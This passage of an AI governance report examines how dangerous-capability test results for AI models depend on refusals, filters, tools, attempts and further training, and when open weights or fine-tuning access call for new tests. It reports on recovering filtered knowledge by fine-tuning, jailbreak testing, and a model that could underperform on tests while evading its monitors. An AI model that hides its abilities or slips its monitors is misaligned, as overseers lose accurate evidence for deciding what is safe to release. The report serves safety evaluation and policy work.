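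| Document filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | Language model, 6.9 billion | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | The model resisted, in its developers' assessment |
| Token filtering (Rathi and Radford) | Language model, 1.8 billion | 13 times the tokens needed to undo unlearning | The model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered one |
| Filtering of viral proteins (Maiwald and colleagues) | Protein model, 3 billion | Up to 1.4 billion tokens, under $80 | The model matched an unfiltered one on average |

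The rows are only roughly comparable because the teams used different filters, attacks and measures of success. One team tested whether the model could answer questions, and the other measured how well it predicted text. O'Brien and colleagues reported that document filtering had a more than tenfold advantage over defences added after training, while Rathi and Radford reported a 1.5-fold advantage. Developers who report that they filtered their training data therefore reveal little about how durable the protection is unless they also describe the filter and the attack.

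It is also unclear how these figures would change in much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues needed at least 30 times as much computing to restore the 3-billion-parameter model as the 150-million-parameter one, and they think the computing required could become a serious obstacle at greater sizes. They also found that larger models needed more tokens to recover, relative to the number used in their original training, while Rathi and Radford found the opposite. Training data may explain part of this difference, since Rathi and Radford gave their larger models more of it, whereas Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. All these models are tiny by current standards. Z.AI has released an open model with a trillion parameters, according to Tse and colleagues.

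### What decides the size of the gap

How far a score rises depends mainly on why the model scored badly. If it refused, the score can rise to match the ability it already had, and an attacker only has to change how the model responds. The password experiments suggest that the training examples need not cover the whole subject.

If the model lacked knowledge, the rise in its score depends on how much the attacker's data and training can teach it, and on how much filtering had lowered the score. In the largest protein model, filtering lowered the mutation score by 0.342 for retroviruses but only by 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. Further training therefore had a lot to restore for retroviruses but almost nothing for the influenza family, so a small rise for that family doesn't show that the filter was durable.

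Further training on related material that the filter allowed can restore some of the missing capability. Maiwald and colleagues further trained their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its average score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. It still scored 0.091 below an unfiltered model that had received the same training. A host that checked customers' data only for viral material would have missed this improvement.

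Filtering training data also does not guarantee that a model lacks the harmful knowledge. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes experiments on models such as Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, and reports that harmful knowledge may persist in a model's internal layers after filtering. Evo 2's developers had excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells from its training data. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on genomes of such viruses and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. As Maiwald and colleagues point out, there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from recovering something the filter had removed.

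The third cause of a low score is weak general skill. Some tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, require many correct steps in a row. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, with no chance to correct a mistake, it finishes the task about 12% of the time (0.9^20). Teaching it one missing fact, so that one step always succeeds, raises this only to about 14%. Making it 95% reliable at every step raises it to 36%. An attacker who wants a large gain therefore has to improve the model's general skill, and removing refusals doesn't help if the model wasn't refusing. OpenAI's gpt-oss, for instance, remained weaker than the hosted model o3 even after Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned it for hacking.

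Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) showed in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that general skill can still improve cheaply. They gave a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters a set of hacking puzzles from a competition for high-school students, and it solved 58% on the first attempt. With a budget of eight hours on one H100 chip (less than $36) and no help from experts or stronger models, they then raised the success rate by more than 40% relative to the starting point, to above 81%.

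Wei and colleagues tried five kinds of improvement: more attempts, more steps within each attempt, instructions that the model revised after failing, a better workflow, and further training on the model's own successes. Only the last requires access to training. It helped even with just 33 successful attempts to learn from, but revising the instructions gave the largest gain for the money. Most of what the team found was therefore an elicitation gap, which customers of a hosted service could also exploit until the host noticed them, while someone with the weights could continue without interruption.

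The result depends on the attacker's computing time and on the target. Preparing better training data or workflows takes a lot of computing at the outset, so an attacker with more than eight hours of it might gain more from them than this experiment suggests. Repeated attempts help only where a failure leaves the target unchanged, as when an attacker studies a copy of a program on their own machine. A login page that locks the account after a few errors may allow just one serious try. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers assess these two situations separately, keep increasing the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and publish the evidence that it has.

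## Stating the test conditions in model cards and safety cases

Unless the developer says what the testers did, readers cannot judge how much a reported score might understate what an attacker could achieve. Model cards describe the test conditions in running prose, so readers can easily miss an omission. A safety case states each condition separately within an argument, so readers can see which conclusions lose support when a condition changes.

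### The conditions a reader needs

| Condition | What the developer should state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and the test dates | Later training may have changed the model's abilities or refusals |
| Refusals | Present, removed, or corrected for in the scoring | A refusal can look like inability |
| Filters | Which ones were on | Filters stay behind on the developer's servers |
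| Tools | Search, code execution, specialist software and the scaffold | Attackers may have better ones |
| Reasoning effort | The setting and any limit on tokens or time | Models often do better with more room to work |
| Attempts | Tries per task, and whether the score is an average or the best result | Some attackers can keep trying |
| Further training | The method, data and computing budget, or "none" | Without it, the result doesn't cover people who can retrain the model |
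| Attacker | Skill, money, time and access | The elicitation should match what this person could do |
| Threshold | The definition and the version of the policy | Developers revise their thresholds |
| Release | The access regime that the result is meant to support | Readers can see when a new plan goes beyond it |

Refusals and filters need separate entries because one can hide a failure of the other. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants built on one checkpoint, with different safeguards switched on. One test asked the model to help someone get around the screening meant to stop companies from making dangerous DNA to order. With all the production safeguards on, the model never helped. With the biology filters off, the first variant refused only 2.1% of the requests, although earlier pre-release models had refused every one. After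 SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the filters. A card that gave only the result with safeguards on would have shown 100% refusals both before and after the fix. Anyone planning to switch off the filters for vetted users would need to know which variant they had.

A model's name may not identify the version precisely enough. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was below OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement, which concerns a model's ability to speed up AI research. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High, while GPT-6.2 Sol, launched the same day, remained below the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Scores listed under a single name can also come from different versions. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older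 models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch.

The number of attempts matters most when a model succeeds only some of the time. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that the model solved 9 of 10 long hacking scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The first figure is more relevant to an attacker who can try repeatedly, and the second to one who gets a single chance. If a model card gives only one number without stating which kind it is, readers cannot tell which attacker it applies to.

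### What OpenAI discloses about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports some of its biology results both with and without refusals. One of the tests for the High threshold, ProtocolQA, has 108 questions about how to fix a faulty laboratory procedure. Astra scored 41.36%, or 45.37% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. Both scores are below the indicative threshold of 54%, so refusals cannot explain why Astra fell short on this test.

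The card concludes that Astra is below the higher biology threshold, Critical, which covers helping experts develop new kinds of threat. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse many of the relevant requests, so it also tested a helpful-only version. On a test of how mutations change a human protein, the ordinary model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, against an indicative threshold of 0.60. On predicting which animals' cells certain bat coronaviruses could enter, the scores were 0.42 and 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. On a third test, about how viruses that infect bacteria evolve, lower scores are better. The ordinary model scored 13.13 and the helpful-only version 12.58, against a threshold of 9.40.

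Removing refusals made little difference on any of the three tests, so refusals were probably not what kept the scores low. The helpful-only version did slightly worse on the protein test, and OpenAI used the higher of the two scores. A reader who saw only the helpful-only result would have had a lower estimate of the model's ability. OpenAI calls its indicative thresholds preliminary and set these three with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts.

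The table compares what OpenAI states alongside its four tests for the Critical biology threshold with what it states alongside one of its cybersecurity tests, in which Astra had to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser.

| Condition | Critical biology tests | Browser attack |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Present and removed, on at least three of the four tests | Not stated |
| Filters | Not stated | Not stated |
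| Tools | Described for two tests, including Python on both and web search on one | A coding agent with web access, debuggers, disassemblers and up to 64 subagents |
| Reasoning effort | Not given with the scores | "Ultra" |
| Attempts or time | Not given with the scores | 29 hours to a first success, then 12 more against the official release |
| Further training | None described apart from the helpful-only version | None described |
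| Attacker | An expert pursuing a new pathogen | Well-resourced groups and smaller operations |
| Release | Public launch with safeguards | Public launch with safeguards |

OpenAI describes the browser attack more fully, and discloses that the first build Astra broke into lacked some of the protections in the public version. That attack supported a finding that Astra had reached a threshold, which would still hold if access became looser. Missing conditions matter more for the biology tests, which supported a finding that Astra had not reached one. A reader has to know how hard the tests pushed the model before applying that result to anyone with more freedom than the testers had.

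Further training is the most important omission for someone thinking about open weights. In its introduction to the capability tests, OpenAI lists "scaffolding and prompting where relevant" among its methods, and mentions fine-tuning only as something that could bring out more capability. The Critical biology result is therefore reasonable evidence about a hosted Astra with fewer refusals, but it doesn't show what people could do by training the model on biology data. OpenAI doesn't suggest that it does, since its judgement about the safeguards concerns Astra's public launch as a hosted model.

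The card also shows that a score measured with safeguards on can be misleading. Under standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required a working demonstration of a software flaw, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted cybersecurity defenders. The lower figure mostly measures how often the safeguards stopped the work.

Two later OpenAI documents suggest useful ways to organise this information. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups the tests that inform each biology threshold and puts "additional informational assessments" under their own heading, which helps readers match evidence to conclusions. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a model tested in medicinal chemistry and genomics. It has a section on trust-based access and reports dangerous-capability tests for that model, so readers don't have to guess whether an older card applies.

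### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 gives a short example of reporting both capability and refusal. The company tested whether the model could run an online political or social influence campaign without human help. Anthropic writes that the helpful-only version was "well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation" and that the fully trained model continued to refuse. Only the first finding might still apply under looser access, depending on how hard the testers tried to elicit the capability.

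Anthropic has two biology thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could do the work of rare experts, whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that "the unsafeguarded Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

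That admission matters because someone who saw only "below CB-2" might conclude that the model was harmless, when Anthropic believed it could be dangerous without its safeguards. The company reached a similar conclusion about the next version, Mythos 5.1, and held it "with some uncertainty". It gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organisations, and in the same passage it announced the release of the related model Fable 5.1 with biological safeguards. Anthropic names the threshold, the kind of attacker and the release in these few lines, but it doesn't mention tools, attempts or further training there, so a reader would need the detailed test descriptions before using the conclusion for anything else.

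Google DeepMind publishes its threshold findings in a separate report. *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information; cybersecurity; machine learning research; and harmful manipulation. It also takes an exploratory approach to misaligned models. The company introduced its framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025, so "below the threshold" could refer to any of three versions. Google DeepMind defines its thresholds as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk if nobody adds mitigations. To interpret a result against that definition, readers also need to know whether the testers removed the model's mitigations and how hard they tried to draw out its capabilities.

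Developers have a good reason to withhold some details. OpenAI keeps its detailed biological attack scenarios private because they could help attackers, and shares them with selected outside experts. The public card likewise summarises a longer internal report on safeguards. But disclosing most of the conditions in the list carries little of this risk. A developer can report that testers made ten attempts per task with web search, or how much computing power they used for further training, without publishing the dangerous questions or the training data.

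### How a safety case separates its parts

A model card reports results, and the reader often has to work out how they support the decision to release. A safety case spells out that reasoning. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) proposed a framework for advanced AI in which the developer first defines the system and the setting in which people will use it, then lists the unacceptable outcomes, and then argues that each is sufficiently unlikely.

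The writer of a safety case usually draws it as a tree. The main claim is at the top, with narrower claims beneath it and evidence at the bottom. Each box in the tree is a *node*. Four kinds of node are especially useful for deciding whether a test result still applies:

- A *claim* is a statement that the developer wants the reader to accept, such as "customers cannot get enough help from this model to make a known biological weapon".
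- *Context* fixes what the claim is about: the model version, the access regime, the attacker and the meaning of "enough help".
- An *assumption* is something that the argument needs but does not prove, such as "customers cannot train the model".
- *Evidence* is a record of something that happened, such as a test score or the result of an attempted break-in.

An accurately reported test score stays true when the access regime changes. If testers recorded 38% in March, the March score is still 38% after the company publishes the weights. But the new access regime changes the context and may make an assumption false, and then the score no longer supports the claim. If a card merges the score, context, assumption and claim into one statement, such as "the model is below our biology threshold", readers can't tell when this has happened.

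*Safety case template for frontier AI*, by Goemans and colleagues, shows the full chain of steps in a safety case for cyberattack risks. The developer starts with *risk models*, which describe who might attack what and how the AI system could help. The developer then derives proxy tasks from each risk model, defines the test settings and adds the results. Each step needs its own justification.

A tree can also make a weak argument look more certain than it is. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined an inability argument about cyber misuse and found it difficult to quantify their confidence. Trying to do so could still improve the case by drawing attention to possible flaws. A developer who cannot give a credible probability for an assumption can at least say what would prove it wrong.

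### Inability arguments and safeguards arguments

An inability argument is that the model cannot give dangerous help. A *safeguards* argument is that the model might be able to, but that refusals, filters, monitoring and bans will prevent attackers from getting enough of that help to matter. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues treat inability as one of four ways to argue that an AI system is safe. The others are that control measures would stop it from causing a catastrophe, that it would not cause one even though it could, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Their framework is mainly about what AI systems might do, but their distinction between inability and control is also useful for thinking about human misuse.

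Inability arguments and safeguards arguments need different evidence. In the best tests of inability, testers switch off the safeguards, remove refusals and try to bring out the model's full ability. To test safeguards, they leave them on and try to get past them. A high refusal rate therefore supports a safeguards argument but not an inability argument.

Large developers now often need both a safeguards argument and an inability argument. GPT-6 Astra is above the High threshold for biology and below Critical, so OpenAI relies on safeguards to block help that a novice might seek, and on the model's inability to give an expert the help needed to create something new. Anthropic argues the same way for Mythos 5, relying on safeguards for CB-1 and inability for CB-2. The below-threshold result supports only the inability half of the argument for releasing each model. Someone who removed the safeguards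 would still have a model above the lower threshold.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a safeguards argument. A red team (people whose job is to attack the system) estimates how much effort it takes to get past the protections. The developer then puts that estimate into a model of how many attackers would give up or fail at that level of effort. The developer repeats the calculation during deployment to keep the risk estimate current, so it can respond when someone finds an easier attack.

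A simplified calculation shows why monitoring can protect a hosted model even if it misses most individual requests. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need "repeated, tailored troubleshooting across multiple steps". Suppose an attacker needs 60 useful exchanges with the model, and each has an independent 5% chance of leading to a permanent ban. The chance of finishing is

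0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

or about 5%. The estimate assumes that a banned attacker cannot simply open another account, and that the bans really are independent of one another. With a downloaded copy, the chance of completing all 60 exchanges without a ban is 100%. The monitoring evidence may have been excellent, but it has no bearing on the downloaded model.

The same is true of evidence from tests of the whole protected system. In OpenAI's account of the Astra tests, SecureBio found that a safeguarded configuration refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones. Four private organisations also looked for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's protections) and found none that met the severity criteria. OpenAI's own testers could often see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which ordinary customers cannot see. This gave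 them an advantage over an attacker using the hosted service, but not over one with the weights.

Inability arguments assume that the model did not deliberately hide its ability, though developers may not write this down. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in a test without being caught. OpenAI produced this behaviour largely by instructing the model to evade monitoring, so it isn't evidence that Astra hid anything in its biology tests. But a clean monitoring record is weaker support for a low score than it would be if the monitors had caught Astra. The experiments with password-locked models suggest that including further training in a test gives an additional check.

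### Keeping the case up to date

A safety case that is sound at launch can be wrong a few months later. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to deal with this, drawing on methods for self-driving cars. The developer writes the argument in a form that software can partly check, and connects its claims to indicators that staff keep measuring after launch. When an indicator crosses a set limit, the system flags the claims that depend on it, and people decide whether to revise them. The paper demonstrates this on the cyber safety case template by Goemans and colleagues.

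An indicator might be the score that outside researchers reach with a new scaffold, or the number of hours a red team needs to get past the filters. A developer could also record what kind of access users have to the model. If the product team proposed letting customers fine-tune it, the system would flag every claim that depends on customers not having that access. This would be more useful than a yearly review, which might come months after the change.

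OpenAI describes a similar practice in its governance framework. It says that it documents why a model's risks are acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold", and that its choice of safety measures takes account of how the model is released and distributed. A developer can easily foresee that the weights of a hosted model might be published, and can record that condition before anyone has an interest in arguing that the old result still applies. Recording it does not settle whether a policy requires the developer to test again.

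### A worked safety case

The company in the opening example, whose biology report is eight months old, might have written the following safety case for its hosted model. The numbers are invented. The test's indicative threshold is 50%, and the company allows a margin of 8 percentage points for gains from better prompts and tools.

| Node | For the hosted model | If the company publishes the weights |
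|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Hosting version 1.2 does not give novices enough help to make a known biological weapon | Does not cover downloaded copies |
| Context 1 | Customers can only send requests, and the company keeps the weights | **Fails** |
| Context 2 | The attacker is a novice working alone for three months with $10,000 | Too narrow, because skilled people can modify the model and share it |
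| Claim 1: inability | No customer can bring the model up to the threshold, even by getting around its refusals | **Loses its support** |
| Evidence 1 | A refusal-free version scored 38% with search, code execution and ten attempts per task | Still true |
| Assumption 1 | Better prompts and tools will add at most 8 points within a year | Too short, because copies will last longer than a year |
| Assumption 2 | The model did not hide its ability | Unchanged, but the company could no longer correct a mistake |
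| Assumption 3 | Customers cannot train the model | **Fails** |
| Claim 2: safeguards | Filters and bans stop most attackers from collecting whatever help the model can give | **Fails** |
| Evidence 2 | A red team took 80 hours to get past the filters, and the monitors caught most of its accounts | Still true, but irrelevant to downloaded copies |
| Assumption 4 | Every request passes through the company's servers | **Fails** |
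| Claim 3: response | The company can tighten access or withdraw the model if it learns of a mistake | **Fails** |

For the hosted model, the inability claim has a reasonable basis because the measured score plus the margin is 38 + 8 = 46%, which is below 50%. If the margin proves too small, the filters and bans still offer protection, and the company can withdraw the model. It therefore appears that three separate things would have to go wrong before the main claim failed.

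These protections all depend on the company keeping the weights private. Publishing them makes Assumption 3 false, so the inability claim no longer covers what users can do. It also makes Assumption 4 false, which removes the filters and bans, and it ends the company's power to withdraw the model. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several protections that looked independent. Adding more filters to the hosted service wouldn't have helped, because they would have failed at the same time.

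Without these nodes, the company no longer has an argument that the open model would be safe, though their loss doesn't show that the model would be dangerous. The March test doesn't establish how much further training would raise the score. Suppose the company now trains the refusal-free version on biology papers, and the score rises by 9 points to 47%. Adding the old margin of 8 points gives 55%, so the company can no longer claim that the model is below the threshold. If training added only 1 point, the total with the margin would be 47%, and the company might be able to build a new inability argument, although it would need a larger margin for a release that it cannot reverse.

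Some of the old work is still useful. The 38% score gives the company a starting point for its new tests, if it plans to publish the weights of the exact version it tested. It may also be able to reuse the tasks and the threshold. It no longer needs the results of the red team's 80 hours of attacks on the filters. Most of the new effort should go into the nodes that failed, especially the effect of further training and the skill of the people who might do it.

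### A conclusion with its limits attached

The company could have prevented much of the later confusion by putting the limits next to the result in its original model card. A suitable paragraph might read:

> From 2 to 20 March 2026, the company tested whether version 1.2 of the model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, as defined in version 3 of its safety policy. The assumed attacker works alone for three months with $10,000. Testers turned the filters off and used a version of the model that does not refuse requests, with web search, code execution and the highest reasoning effort. They made ten attempts at each task and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. They did not train the model further on biology. The model scored 38%, against an indicative threshold of 50%, and the company allows 8 points for better prompts and tools. The company concludes that version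 1.2 is below the threshold for customers who use it through the safeguarded API. The conclusion does not cover fine-tuning access or open weights. It expires on 20 March 2027, or earlier if the company retrains the model, adds stronger tools, lets customers train it, publishes the weights or changes the threshold; if someone steals the weights; or if any method raises the score by more than 8 points. If the company relaxes the filters, it must review the safeguards again, but it may keep using the 38% score.

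In the paragraph, theft has the same effect as publication because a thief can retrain a stolen copy and use it without filters or monitoring. Relaxing the filters requires a new review of only the safeguards argument, because the testers had already switched the filters off.

The company must actively monitor for two of the triggers. It will learn about a better elicitation method only if its staff follow outside research or continue testing, and it may not notice a theft at once. A named person inside the company should therefore own the paragraph, check the triggers and have the authority to withdraw the conclusion. Otherwise the product team may check only the expiry date, which in November 2026, eight months after the tests, would still be four months away. The conclusion would then look valid right up to the day the company published the weights.

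## Deciding whether a change in access calls for new tests

If a developer has set no expiry conditions for a test result, its general safety policy and the law determine whether it must test again before loosening access. Most of these rules are triggered by changes in the model, such as new training or a jump in ability, and fewer by changes in what people outside the company can do with it. Several current rules don't clearly require a new test if the only change since the last one is that the company is publishing the weights.

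### OpenAI's rule on deployment conditions

Section 3.2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already addresses the risks. One of its examples is "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that makes the old capabilities or safeguards report "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI's list of such changes includes enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights and adding significant new features.

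A covered model goes through OpenAI's full set of automated tests. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that weighs the results, can then conclude that the model is below the threshold, recommend safeguards or ask for more detailed tests. Under Section 3.1, testers should fit their methods to the expected access, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". Rerunning the old test on the hosted version would therefore not be enough before an open release, even with the same questions and tools.

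The wording could mean that releasing weights always requires a new test, or that it requires one only when the old report no longer reasonably applies. The narrower reading fits the grammar better, but under it the company must judge the old report before it has new evidence. In the worked safety case, the model scored 38% and the company allowed 8 points for better prompts and tools, which left a margin of 4 points below the 50% threshold. If the staff believe that outsiders' training would add 3 points, they can decide that the report still applies and skip the test, but if they believe it would add 5, they have to run it. Nobody at the company has trained the model on biology, so they can't find out which belief is right without running the test.

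OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group settles ambiguous cases. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes the final decision on each deployment and can act without the group. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. This process depends on someone noticing that a case is ambiguous, and a product team that sees fine-tuning as an ordinary new feature may never raise the question.

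OpenAI also promises to publish information about its test results for "major deployments", including the scope of the testing and the reasons for the decision to deploy, though it may redact or summarise this information. The promise doesn't cover a decision that no new test was necessary, so outsiders might learn of the new access without learning why the company thought the old result was good enough.

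### Models derived from a below-threshold model

Under footnote 6 of the framework, models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantises from one it has already found to be below High "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. Distilling means training a model, usually a smaller one, on another model's outputs. Quantising means storing the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.

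The exemption saves a lot of work, because a developer may produce many variants of one model, and a smaller or compressed copy is usually no more capable than the original. But the footnote depends on whether the model has become more capable, while the clause on deployment conditions depends on whether the old report still fits the way people will use it. The two can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether new tests are needed.

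Suppose a developer has a hosted model that scored 38% without refusals, against a threshold of 50%. It distils a smaller version, which scores 33%, and publishes the weights. The smaller model is less capable, so the footnote appears to exempt it. Outsiders then train it on biology papers, and its score rises to 52%. The clause on deployment conditions might not cover this release either, because it refers to "an existing model" and nobody had deployed the small one before. Another example in Section 3.2 covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, but a small distilled model may not count as a frontier model.

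The footnote is better read as describing what is ordinarily true than as excusing an open release from testing. Section 3.2 lists the release of weights as a reason to look again, and its general test still covers any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. The footnote also refers to models that OpenAI itself derives, so it offers no assurance about models that customers or downloaders make. However, it does not mention access, and a team that wanted to avoid a test could cite it.

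The exemption is sound when the original model's test covered access at least as loose as that planned for the derived model. Anyone with the original weights could also distil, quantise or fine-tune them, so if the original stayed well below the threshold after strong adversarial fine-tuning, that result is considerable evidence about its derivatives, though the developer may have training data that outsiders lack. If testers tested the original only as a hosted model that customers could not train, the exemption should cover only derivatives that the developer hosts in the same way. OpenAI could remove most of the tension by adding that condition to the footnote.

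### The rewrite announced in August 2026

These clauses may not last. As of August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" its framework in response. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewrite as already under way.

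OpenAI appears not to have published a new version of its framework by the start of December 2026. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical under the existing framework and linked to its announcement of the 2025 update. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentioned work on a framework for safety cases that developers would prepare before continuing large training runs. OpenAI's October card for GPT-Rosalind-6 still grouped the results under the 2025 version's three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

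Sections 3.1 and 3.2 and footnote 6 therefore remain the latest public wording. The changes OpenAI described in August mostly concern the training and internal testing of models: stronger isolation from the internet, closer monitoring and more evidence of good behaviour during training. None covers re-testing a finished model when outsiders get less restricted access. Anyone who relies on the 2025 clauses will need to check whether the rewritten version keeps them.

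### Duties under European and Californian law

OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as applying relevant parts of the *Preparedness Framework*, the foundation of its approach, to specific regulations. It serves as the published safety framework required by California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and as the public summary of OpenAI's safety framework under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers smaller harms than the *Preparedness Framework*, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, compared with thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

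For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI commits to updating its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. If the conditions OpenAI records with its justification say that customers cannot train the model, launching a fine-tuning service would clearly undermine that justification. If the record contains only general remarks about new risks, staff would have to make that case from scratch.

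For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether the report needs an update. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, a suitable comparison model. The exception for unchanged capabilities makes sense for a hosted model that customers use much as before. It works poorly when access has changed, because it can still apply on the day the company publishes the model's weights, before anyone has retrained them. Any requirement to respond to the release would then have to come from the separate duty to act when the justification fails. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it updates a model or has reason to believe that the model's risk profile has changed, but it does not commit to running them in every case.

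The European code also requires providers to update the report, but its timing is stricter when a provider deliberately changes a model already on the market. The provider must finish the risk assessment and the update before making the change available. Under the code, tests should also match how people will use the model, so a test limited to chat requests would be poor evidence for a fine-tuning service. Publishing unchanged weights is still an awkward case because it changes how the model is distributed, not the model itself. The stronger argument for an update is that the old justification relied on the provider keeping the weights.

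Tse and colleagues explain that, under European rules, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its legal provider once the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold for this: the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Fine-tuning a model on a few dozen examples to remove its refusals uses far less. The law is therefore unlikely to make someone who removes a large model's safeguards responsible for testing the modified model, so the original developer's test before release may be the only one.

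SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers have to include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law leaves them to explain, in their own frameworks, how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. If a company hosts a model for eight months and then publishes its weights unchanged, the model is neither clearly new nor clearly modified, so the company could argue that it does not have to publish a new report. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which excludes many smaller open models.

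Large developers must also comply with the framework they publish under SB 53. For OpenAI, that is the governance framework, whose examples of reasons to reassess do not include releasing weights or launching fine-tuning. The *Preparedness Framework* lists both. OpenAI's clearest commitment to retest after a change in access is therefore outside the document that California law requires it to follow.

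### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on Risk Reports, which explain how a model's capabilities, the ways it might cause harm and the active protections fit together, and assess the overall risk. Since the assessment depends partly on the protections, removing one could change its conclusion. In May 2026, Anthropic refined how it updates its assessment of an individual model between regular reports (Anthropic, 2026).

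Anthropic's policy suits a company that keeps its weights private. Its recommendations to the industry call for a strong argument that people will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe through a company's products or "via theft of model weights". The harm from theft gives some indication of the harm from publication, but much of the argument about theft relies on security measures that make it unlikely. If Anthropic published the weights, that part of the argument would no longer apply, and the company would have to show what people could do with them.

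Anthropic also says a developer might write one analysis for a broad category of models instead of one for every release. As with OpenAI's footnote on derived models, this works if the category specifies limits on access. For example, an analysis of "hosted models that customers cannot train" could cover several versions of similar ability, but a developer could wrongly apply an analysis of "models of this size" to an open release.

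Under the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, and assesses later versions again if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. A change in access that leaves the weights unchanged meets neither condition. The company's safety buffers, which it measures in effective compute or months, don't cover such changes either. Testers can use the buffers to decide when a stronger model is due for a test, but publishing an existing model uses no compute and can happen at any time.

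### Release mode as a reason to test again

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 does make a change in access a trigger for new tests. Tse and colleagues call on developers to re-test "the affected components" after a material change in training data, later training methods, architecture, tools and agent abilities, or release mode, rather than rely on earlier assessments by default. They also say that, before any open-weight release, developers need to test the worst a model could do after adversarial fine-tuning.

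The rule is practical because it requires new work only on the components that the change affects. A developer that moves from a safeguarded API to open weights has no reason to test its account bans again, but it needs to find out what further training can add to the model's capabilities. If it gives a hosted model a better search tool, it may need to repeat the tests in which search could help, but not those on memorised facts.

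Developers still have to decide which changes are material and which components they affect. The framework is voluntary, and no outside body checks those decisions. Moving from a safeguarded API to public weights would very likely be material, but expanding access from ten vetted laboratories to fifty might or might not be. The framework also recommends lower danger thresholds for open models, so a developer may have to judge the new score by a stricter standard than the old one.

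### The rules compared

The table covers the reasons for a new test or a wider review, because some of the rules require a developer to reconsider the risk but not to run new tests.

| Rule | What triggers a new test or review | Who decides | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
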